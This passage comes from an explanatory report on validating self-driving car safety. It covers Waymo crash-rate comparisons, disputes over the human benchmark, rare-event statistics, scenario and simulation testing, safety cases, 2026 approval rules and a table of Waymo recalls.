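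Waymo's own researchers published the most recent peer-reviewed version of this comparison, which covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found statistically significant reductions in all three outcomes. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with injuries was 96% lower than for human drivers (95% interval 87–99%) and the rate with airbag deployments was 91% lower (76–98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

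Waymo has passed all six of RAND's distances for injuries and crashes. In June, it had not passed any of the distances for deaths, but it was less than 4 million miles short of the first. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo added 50 million miles in the previous three months. At that rate, it would have covered the remaining miles in about a week.

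But the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The description suggests that the Waymo car did little to cause this. The death still counts, because the human death rate includes crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. It would need about 44 years to drive 8.8 billion miles at 50 million miles a quarter.

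RAND's main conclusion was that developers cannot prove their cars are safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo drove most of its miles in a service it had already opened to the public, so its record doesn't refute this conclusion.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo chooses the method behind its own comparison, so an outside check is especially useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Operators must report even minor contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS therefore read the operators' reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo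 robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

Results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the five areas, at 90%. Both comparisons favor Waymo in San Francisco, but they differ in the size of its advantage. They count different crashes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low IIHS figure. If drivers in San Francisco rarely report crashes without injuries, human driving there looks safer than it is.

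Waymo also corrects for unreported human crashes. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which raises the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 per million miles. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It does not make this correction for the other two outcomes in the table.

A more awkward problem is that robotaxis often drive empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In the independent preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of those with driverless cars caused an injury, against 66% of those with human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

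Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. This is a good reply, because airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. By a rough calculation, if Waymo's cars had always carried passengers and injuries had risen in the proportion Jang found (44 to 28), Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes, still about 72% below the human figure.

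Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash overstates how severe robotaxi crashes are. Across all operators, Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed, and 159 after which the other party's vehicle was. Operators tow cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even when the damage is slight.

Others object to comparing Waymo with average drivers, who include drunk and distracted people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who argue that Waymo's numbers mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly address these objections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims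 than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, many of which have such braking, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

No one has a good benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive. Kalra and Paddock cite a figure that 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol. Removing the same share of the 58 expected serious crashes would leave 34, compared with Waymo's three. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that drunk drivers can't account for the whole difference either.

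Crash rates also vary by time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo analysis of 127 million miles, found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekdays were 2 to 4.8 times the average. Waymo's main comparison with human drivers uses annual mileage, so it can't adjust for this. In the time-of-day analysis, Waymo's rates of injury and airbag crashes were significantly lower than the human rates at every time examined.

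Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes them look safer. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), his message to a mailing list for safety engineers, gives examples such as counting only paid insurance claims or only crashes that were mostly the company's fault. Waymo's main comparison avoids both, and anyone can download the data behind it. Its competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for them.

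### New software and new cities

A crash record describes the software that was driving at the time. Koopman points out that every software update, perhaps as often as weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because dividing them by version would leave too few miles in each group for statistical analysis.

At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's whole fleet drives about 15 million miles in four weeks. Human drivers would have about three serious crashes in that distance. If a new software version ran on the whole fleet for four weeks and had none, Waymo could just about claim with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers on this measure. But Waymo could not tell whether the new version was much more dangerous than its earlier ones. Those had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so a version ten times as dangerous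 would have fewer than two in four weeks, on average. Four weeks of driving would also provide almost no evidence about the rate of deaths.

Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data from different versions of a safety technology, and that most of its miles are recent. Its reduction in injury crashes has also been stable, at 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% after 271 million, although the software changed repeatedly in between. That is decent evidence that Waymo's process for approving updates works, but it doesn't rule out an update that goes badly wrong, and it doesn't apply to a company with a different process.

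Miles driven in one city are some evidence of how a system will drive in another, since pedestrians and traffic lights behave much alike in both. But streets clearly differ, as Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. None of the five areas gets appreciable snow, so Waymo has learned very little about driving in it from 271 million miles. How much the evidence from one city applies to another is a matter of judgement that mileage alone can't settle.

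### Rare situations behind a good average

Self-driving cars can have an excellent average safety record even if they fail every time in one particular situation. Suppose one kind of situation comes up once every 100 million miles, a human driver would handle it easily, and Waymo's cars always have a serious crash in it. In 271 million miles, Waymo would expect two or three such crashes. Those could be all of its serious crashes, and its total would still be 95% below the human figure.

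Injury counts also miss the many dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's driverless freeway service after cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo had already issued a safety recall over the same problem. Waymo said the latest work-zone incident involved no collision or injury. Such an incident would not change the injury statistics, which cover only surface streets in any case.

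Averages can also hide a transfer of risk from one group of people to another. Koopman lists such transfers among the "risk hot-spots" that affect whether the public accepts the cars. Waymo's figures show no such transfer to the groups they cover, since injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But the figures can't show whether smaller groups, such as wheelchair users or road workers, benefit equally.

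### When the rare situations are very many

Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that there may be far too many kinds of rare situations for a large fleet to meet them all and its engineers to prepare the system for each. In a heavy-tailed distribution, each rare kind of event almost never happens, but there are so many kinds that one or another happens quite often.

Take 10,000 kinds of situation, each of which a car meets once per billion miles on average. Together they occur 10,000 times per billion miles, or once every 100,000 miles. After m miles, the chance that the fleet has not yet met a given kind is e^(−m/1,000,000,000), so the expected number of kinds it has met is

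10,000 × (1 − e^(−m/1,000,000,000))

After 100 million miles, the fleet has had about 1,000 of these encounters, of only about 950 different kinds. The last column of the table shows how often a car would still meet an unfixed kind, even if engineers fixed each kind perfectly the first time it appeared.

| Miles driven | Kinds met | Kinds not yet met | Miles between new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
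| 100 million | 952 | 9,048 | 110,500 |
| 271 million | 2,376 | 7,624 | 131,000 |
| 1 billion | 6,321 | 3,679 | 272,000 |
| 3 billion | 9,502 | 498 | 2 million |

After 100 million miles and about 950 perfect repairs, the fleet meets new kinds of situation only about 10% less often than at the start. If there were instead only 10 kinds, each occurring once per million miles, the fleet would also start with one encounter every 100,000 miles. But after 100 million miles it would have met each kind about 100 times, and engineers could have fixed all ten. Two fleets can therefore start with the same rate of surprises and have very different prospects of improving.

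In a related argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the whole problem to the combination of rare dangerous events and enormously varied driving conditions. It applies this explanation to the development of perception, prediction and planning as well as to testing.

Waymo says its fleet now drives so much that many challenging situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, happen regularly. The fleet would regularly meet a situation that occurs once per million miles, about four times a week, but it would meet one that occurs once per billion miles only about once in five years.

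The numbers in Koopman's argument are open to challenge. Nobody knows whether there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation or 100, and a car can handle a situation safely without having met it before. It may only need to notice something in the road and stop. If there were 10,000 kinds, Waymo's cars would have had about 2,700 of these encounters in 271 million miles. If 1% of them had ended in a serious crash, there would have been 27 such crashes, but there were three. So Waymo's cars either handle nearly all rare situations without serious harm or meet fewer of them than the example assumes.

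Developers can also use their own logs to estimate how heavy the tail is, with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past surprises whose kind has appeared exactly once. In the example with 10,000 kinds, about 905 of the first 1,000 encounters would be of kinds that appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next would be new is about 90%. With 10 kinds that had each appeared 100 times, the estimate would be zero. Deciding what counts as the same kind is difficult, however. A sofa and a mattress on the road could be one kind or two, and a detector may handle them differently.

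### Combining miles with other evidence

RAND's formulas leave out anything known about a car before it starts driving on the road. Engineers already have some knowledge from simulation, closed-track tests and earlier versions, and Bayesian statistics can combine it with mileage.

One common method describes prior belief about the failure rate by a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β, as if the car had already driven β miles with α failures. After n real miles with k failures, the parameters become α + k and β + n, and the estimated rate is (α + k)/(β + n).

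Suppose a fleet has driven 271 million miles with one death. With α = 1 and β = 0, which treats all death rates as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the fleet's true rate is below the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 79%. If engineers instead treat their earlier evidence as worth 200 million miles (β = 200 million), the probability is 96%. The difference comes entirely from the prior belief. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), which proposes a Gamma distribution for such tests, calls this belief an "elusive" quantity to determine.

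Littlewood and Strigini showed that a failure-free record proves little without strong prior evidence. If all failure rates are treated as equally likely beforehand (α = 1, β = 0), a system that has driven t miles without a failure has a t/(t + s) probability of driving another s miles without one. Under that assumption, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death has only a one-half probability of driving another 100 million without one.

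Strigini and others later developed a more cautious approach, conservative Bayesian inference, and applied it to self-driving cars in 2019. Engineers state only one belief, such as a 90% probability that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that belief. It puts the 90% exactly at a tenth of the human rate, and the other 10% just above the human rate, where a bad fleet is hardest to tell from a good one. Let a be a tenth of the human rate H, and let θ be the engineers' initial confidence. After n miles without a death, the probability that the fleet is no worse than human drivers is at least

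θe^(−an) / (θe^(−an) + (1 − θ)e^(−Hn))

With θ = 0.9, the probability reaches 95% after about 76 million miles, just over a quarter of RAND's 275 million. With θ = 0.5, it takes 300 million miles.

The same approach can allow for a software update. Engineers might count each mile driven on the old software as a fifth of a mile, which would turn 271 million miles into 54 million. They would need to justify that fraction, just as they need to justify being 90% confident before the car has driven a mile. For a learned detector, much of the justification has to come from simulation, so it depends on which scenarios the engineers simulate and how closely the simulated sensors match real ones.

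## How scenarios and simulation choose which inputs to test

Engineers learn very little from most of the miles a self-driving car covers on public roads, because the car handles nearly all of them easily. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing as testing on representative and safety-critical traffic situations instead of relying only on total mileage. This takes far less driving, but engineers have to choose the situations.

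### From the operational design domain to a test result

Engineers start by writing down the operational design domain in terms a computer can check, such as roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, rain below a certain intensity and no level crossings. They use this definition to leave out scenarios outside the domain and to find scenarios at its edge, such as rain that gets heavier until the car has to stop.

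They then collect scenarios. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) proposed taking critical scenarios from accident data and ordinary ones from recorded driving. Experts can add situations that seem plausible but haven't been recorded. Each source leaves some situations out. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) points out that crash databases contain only information about human drivers. These databases therefore miss errors that human drivers don't make, such as discarding a pedestrian's past positions each time the system reclassifies her. Driving logs contain only situations the fleet has already met, and experts can add only those they can imagine.

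A scenario starts as a description, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead". Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) call this a functional scenario. Engineers turn it into a logical scenario by adding parameters with ranges, for example a gap of 5 to 60 metres and a speed difference of 0 to 15 metres per second. Picking one value for each parameter gives a concrete scenario, which a computer can run.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose the other car cuts in d metres ahead, and the test car is travelling v metres per second faster. If the test car starts to brake after t seconds and slows at a metres per second squared, it avoids a collision when

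d ≥ vt + v²/(2a)

At v = 10 metres per second, a careful human driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs a gap of about 17 metres. A driving system that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres. Almost any system would pass at 50 metres and none could pass at 5, so engineers learn most from testing the gaps in between. If the car only has to match a careful human driver, a crash counts as a failure at 20 metres but not at 12, even though the driving system should have been able to avoid the crash at 12 metres.

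Engineers do most runs in simulation, where they can test thousands of gaps overnight. Because the simulator places every object in the scene, it also provides the correct answers for checking the detector, which removes much of the oracle problem. Engineers then repeat a sample of the runs with a real car on a closed track. If the car brakes half a second later on the track than in simulation, some part of the simulation is inaccurate.

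Balcombe notes that making real conditions match a specified scenario is very difficult or impossible, so public roads are unsuitable for staging one. Engineers drive on public roads to find scenarios missing from their list.

To judge coverage, engineers can count how many pairs of conditions their tests include, or check what share of recorded driving matches some scenario on the list. Neither figure is a crash rate. To get one, they multiply how often each scenario occurs, fᵢ, by the probability pᵢ that the car crashes in it, and add up the results:

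crash rate = Σ fᵢpᵢ

Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car once every 20 miles, and the car crashes in one out of 100 million of these cut-ins. That adds one crash per 2 billion miles to the car's estimated crash rate. If a road worker steps out in front of the car once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits the worker in one out of 1,000 cases, that adds one crash per 100 million miles, or 20 times as many. The estimate omits any scenario that engineers left off their list, however dangerous it is.

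### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with this gap. It covers harm that a car causes when nothing in it is broken but its sensors or software aren't good enough for the situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed circuit. The Tempe crash is an example of the first kind of harm, since Uber's system reported no sensor fault and worked as designed. ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups, shown here with invented examples.

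| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for people on a lit crosswalk, and engineers have tested this | Engineers know that a low sun can hide a traffic light from the camera |
| Unknown | The car would avoid a loose horse, but nobody has tried it | The car would miss a person carrying a large mirror, and nobody has thought of it |

Testing moves scenarios from the bottom row to the top. Engineers can then shrink the known hazardous group by improving the design or narrowing the operational design domain, for example by routing cars away from streets that face the setting sun.

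Nobody can directly measure the group of unknown hazardous scenarios, because any scenario engineers can list and test is no longer unknown. A car that passes all 10,000 scenarios on a list may have ten or ten thousand dangerous weaknesses that the list doesn't cover.

Engineers therefore rely on indirect evidence from road driving, such as the crash record and the number of new surprises, to help estimate how often the car encounters unknown hazards. This evidence does not identify the hazards themselves.

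### Searching for failures

A good driving system rarely fails when engineers vary the parameters at random, so they can use a search program that chooses each run based on the results of earlier ones. The search works best with a score that changes before anything goes wrong, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian. If starting the pedestrian a metre farther left reduces that distance from 4 metres to 3, the program can try starting her even farther left. If the only score were "crash" or "no crash", all safe runs would score the same, and even a million of them would give the program almost no information about what to try next.

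Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) applied this kind of search to perception in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their tool, SimsV, starts with a few scenarios and repeatedly changes the pedestrians and vehicles in them, including their positions and paths. A simulator produces matching camera images and lidar data for Baidu's Apollo 7.0. SimsV has each object's true position, so it can favour scenarios in which Apollo misses more objects. Apollo also drives using its own faulty detections, so the researchers can see which perception failures lead to danger. They report several severe problems, including collisions.

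SimsV can also favour scenarios that activate new parts of Apollo's neural networks, on the theory that unfamiliar activity may reveal untested behaviour. Recording this activity takes so much computing that the researchers had to run the simulation at a fifth of normal speed.

In *ReMAV*, Sharif and Marijan (2023) narrowed the search by first recording a driving model in ordinary simulated traffic and estimating when its decisions were uncertain. They then disturbed the camera images or the behaviour of other road users only at those moments. Under these disturbances, the model hit other vehicles 35% more often than in normal driving, pedestrians 48% more often and objects 23% more often, and it left the road 50% more often. The researchers trained the model themselves on images of only 168 by 168 pixels, so the figures are better evidence for the search method than for weaknesses in commercial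 cars.

A search can prove that a failure exists but not how often it would happen. A program rewarded only for crashes might learn to surround the test car and ram it, which real traffic almost never does. To get a crash rate from the program's results, engineers have to work out how likely each crash would be on a real road.

### Counting rare failures with importance sampling

Suppose a car fails in one simulated drive in a million when the traffic behaves naturally. If engineers run n drives and count the failures, the typical error of their estimate, as a share of the true failure probability μ, is

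√[(1 − μ)/(μn)]

To bring this down to 10%, they need about 100 million drives, which would include about 100 failures.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in simulation and then corrects for the change. For example, a car might fail only when the car ahead brakes hard and a car in the next lane blocks the way out during the same drive. These two events are unrelated, and each happens in one drive in 1,000. The engineers alter the simulation so that the hard braking happens in one drive in 5 and the blocked lane in one drive in 2. The car now fails in one drive in 10. Failures are 200 × 500, or 100,000, times as common as before, so the engineers count each one as a hundred-thousandth of a failure.

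In general, if a drive x has probability p(x) in natural traffic and q(x) in the altered simulation, its weight is p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed drives, divided by the number of all drives:

estimate = (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

In the example, every failure has the same weight, which is the ideal case. The typical error for n drives is √[0.9/(0.1n)], or 10% for 900 drives. About 90 of those drives fail, so the estimated failure rate is 90 × 0.00001/900, or one in a million. If the weights varied a lot, a few heavily weighted failures would make up most of the sum, and the engineers would need more drives to get the same precision.

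Now suppose the car also fails, in three drives out of a million, when a child runs out from behind a van on an otherwise clear road. The engineers haven't thought of this, so they haven't made it more common in their tests. Their 900 drives have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including such a failure. They will almost certainly report a failure probability of one in a million, give or take 10%, when the true figure is four in a million. The stated error is small because they calculate it only from the failures that occurred.

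*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that methods which treat the driving system as a black box can underestimate the probability of failure without anyone noticing. Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper limit on that probability instead of a best estimate. A neural network learns from trial runs which scenarios are dangerous, and draws a boundary wide enough to contain every failure. The probability that a scenario falls inside the boundary is therefore at least as high as the probability of a failure.

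The guarantee that no failure lies outside the boundary holds only if a car that crashes at one gap and closing speed would also crash at every smaller gap combined with a higher closing speed. This is a reasonable assumption about braking but a poor one about a learned detector, which may miss a pedestrian at 35 metres and detect her at 30.

### Training traffic to test cars

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to self-driving cars. They trained a neural network to control the traffic around a simulated car. The other vehicles mostly behaved as in recordings of real driving, but at selected moments one of them made a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability that the network had learned. The researchers then weighted each crash by how likely the same moves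 would be in natural traffic.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because crashes are so rare that the network gets almost no useful feedback. Feng and colleagues instead trained the network only on the moments when a crash was near. They first tried this on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned a reward for each crash. The network learned to cause crashes when their method discarded 99.3% of the time steps, but made no progress when they used all the data.

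In the main experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres at a time on a two-lane motorway. It crashed in about one drive in 6 million with natural traffic and about one in 300 with the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives with natural traffic and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. About 9,000 drives would have been enough if every crash had carried the same weight, so the sampling was good but far from ideal.

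The researchers checked their method against 234 million natural drives. After weighting, the rate of each type of crash, the severity of crashes and the pattern of near misses all matched those in the natural drives, within the precision of the estimates. This is strong evidence that the sampler had not missed an important kind of crash in that environment. They could make this check only because natural crashes were common enough to count. Developers whose cars hardly ever fail need importance sampling most, but they usually can't run enough natural drives to make such a check.

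In one version of the same experiment, the network's training data came from the same driving policy it was being trained to improve. Crashes became more common as training went on, which looked like success, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. The researchers fixed this by gathering the data with a separate policy that stayed the same throughout.

They also tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks in Michigan. The car drove on real tarmac among virtual vehicles, and a computer synchronized their movements with the car's. Their traffic simulator, SUMO, calculates how vehicles move but doesn't produce images or lidar points, so these tests cover how the car responds to other vehicles, not whether its detector finds them.

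Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average the estimates match the result of natural simulated driving. If the simulated traffic contains too few drunk drivers, or none on the wrong side of the road, both methods give the same wrong answer.

Later work has extended the method. The traffic that a network learns against one car may not reveal another car's weaknesses, so *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several stand-in models of the car and adjusts their influence as results come in. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* uses "risk fields", which supply a danger signal throughout a drive, so that training doesn't depend on rare crashes for feedback.

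### Simulated cameras and lidars

A simulation that tests the detector has to produce sensor data. Physics-based simulators calculate this data from a 3D model of the scene. For each lidar beam, the program follows a straight line to the first surface it hits, calculates the distance, and estimates the strength of the echo from the surface's material and angle. For cameras, it renders an image much as a video game does. CARLA and the simulator used with SimsV were both built on game engines. Engineers can inspect every step, but the data include only the effects programmed into the simulator, so one that doesn't model reflections will never produce a ghost car behind a guardrail.

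Learned simulators get these effects from recordings. One popular technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, turns recorded images into a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can render from new positions. Waymo (2026) points out that such reconstructions break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the recordings don't show what would be visible from there. If the original car braked behind a parked lorry, for example, its cameras did not record the pavement on the other side.

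In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates the scene instead of reconstructing it. It builds on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos, and it produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change how the car drives, for example to find out what would have happened if it had not given way. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a tyrannosaur.

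The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data for Waymo's sensors. Waymo says this gives the most realistic results because the scenes come from actual footage. But a dashcam records no lidar echoes, so the model must infer them from the picture. The lidar data for the elephant are also partly a guess, because Waymo's cars have presumably encountered very few elephants. The model may well place the points correctly but get the strength of the echoes wrong, and a detector that relies on that strength would then behave differently on a real road than in simulation.

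This matters little for elephants but a great deal for smoke, which can make cameras and lidar fail together. Waymo shows its model generating a drive out of a raging fire, but the announcement gives no figures on whether the simulated smoke scatters laser pulses as real smoke does. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the company shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

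Researchers have measured the gap between simulated and real data for older simulators, mostly by training on one and testing on the other. In *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), Tsai, Hung and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene. It scored 36.6 out of 100 on photographs of European streets when trained on images from Grand Theft Auto V, and 65.1 when trained on real photographs. In *Driving in the Matrix* (2017), Johnson-Roberson and colleagues found that a car detector trained on game images could beat one trained on about 3,000 real photographs, but only with tens of thousands of game images.

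These results show that simulated images differ from real ones in ways that affect a network, but the images came from a 2013 video game, and newer simulators are far more realistic. Testers also need to know whether a finished detector makes the same mistakes in simulation and in the real world, which is a slightly different question from the one studied here. The closest evidence comes from Tian and colleagues' tests on Apollo, in which a real car reproduced most, but not all, of the simulated failures they tried.

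Matching average scores don't show that a simulator predicts individual failures, either. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians in real recordings and 100 in simulated copies of the same scenes, but only 20 pedestrians are missed in both. The detection rates match, yet 80 of the simulated failures don't occur in the real recordings, and the simulation doesn't reproduce 80 of the real ones. Engineers who used it to search for failures would spend much of their time fixing problems that don't exist on the road. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* describes the gap between simulated and real-world tests as an emerging topic of great importance.

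### Safety cases

Regulators usually ask developers for a safety case, and none asks them to test every input. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. It starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones. The claim "the car is acceptably safe around pedestrians at night" might depend on claims about how far away the detector finds people, how soon the car brakes and how the system detects a dirty lens. Each narrower claim needs evidence, such as simulation results, track tests or road data, and a statement of the assumptions behind it.

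The best-known standard for writing a safety case is UL 4600, which the American safety organization UL first published in 2020, with Koopman as its main author. It lists hazards and weaknesses that the safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular tests. It also calls for developers to keep checking their claims after the cars go into service. For example, if the safety case relies on the car rarely braking late for pedestrians, the developer has to track how often it brakes late.

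Regulators are still working out which measurements give early warning of a crash. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of two simple measurements on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. When one crash was paired with one stretch of normal driving, following distance correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. Both are useful signals, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms would still be false.

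The main argument for safety cases is that developers can tune a car to pass any fixed set of tests, and that such tests soon fall behind the technology. The main argument against them is that the company writes its own case and chooses the evidence. An assessor can check the quality of a simulation included in the case much more easily than she can notice that a hazard is missing, and she doesn't know the scenarios in ISO 21448's unknown hazardous group any more than the company does.

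### Approval rules in late 2026

The United Nations forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. It adopted two with nearly the same requirements because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports unanimous support for Regulation 185 and 13 votes in favour of Regulation 26.

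Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) had reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month.

The rules require a driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must provide a safety case, pass an audit of how they manage safety, and show that their simulation tools are credible. They must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and report on the cars' performance after release.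 Japan's representative explains in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary of the negotiations, that the rules depend more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

Assessors also run some tests of their own. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they can choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and these scenarios may lie inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. A good assessor can use this freedom to test the weakest claim, but can still run only a few tests.

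National and regional rules differ mainly in whether anyone has to approve the car before it drives.

- The European Union has had its own approval rules since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426, published on EUR-Lex, combines performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime.
- In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The government has planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help open the way for self-driving cars in Britain.
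- The United States has no federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the existing safety standards, and NHTSA can order a safety recall if it finds a defect. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA began collecting comments for new guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs until July 2027, and the guidance will be voluntary. States can set their own conditions, as California did when it restricted Waymo's freeway service.
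- China told the UN negotiators in January that its national regulation builds on the draft global one and adds more detailed provisions, as GlobalAutoRegs records.

The UN rules already need corrections. In September, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment method, and assessment methods that match no requirement. The FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the rules but warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating them as "the definitive validation" of the technology.

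End-to-end models are harder to test because they may not produce separate outputs for detection, prediction and planning. A safety case for a modular system can make a separate claim about each of these and support it with its own tests. In October, Japan told the UN working group that end-to-end models make it difficult to reproduce a failure or find its cause after an accident, and proposed that the group consider whether these models need their own requirements.

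## What happens when a car on the road meets an untested situation

A car that has passed every required test will still meet situations that nobody tested. The best public record of what happens then comes from Waymo's safety recalls since late 2025. For each recall, the manufacturer has to send NHTSA a report on the defect, how the company found it and how it will fix it. These reports are less independent than the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash because the company writes them itself.

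To locate a failure, it helps to check whether the sensors recorded the hazard, the software identified it, and the system prioritized it correctly over other aims, such as keeping out of another vehicle's way. Each problem needs a different repair. An extra lidar may help a car that never sensed a row of cones, but it won't help one that detected the cones and drove between them.

| Waymo recall | Cars | Sensed? | Recognized? | Right priority? |
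|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not the depth | No |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Probably | Not in Phoenix; unclear in the Bay Area | Unclear |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | Yes, until traffic hid the officer | Yes, at first | Unclear |

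### Flooded roads and school buses

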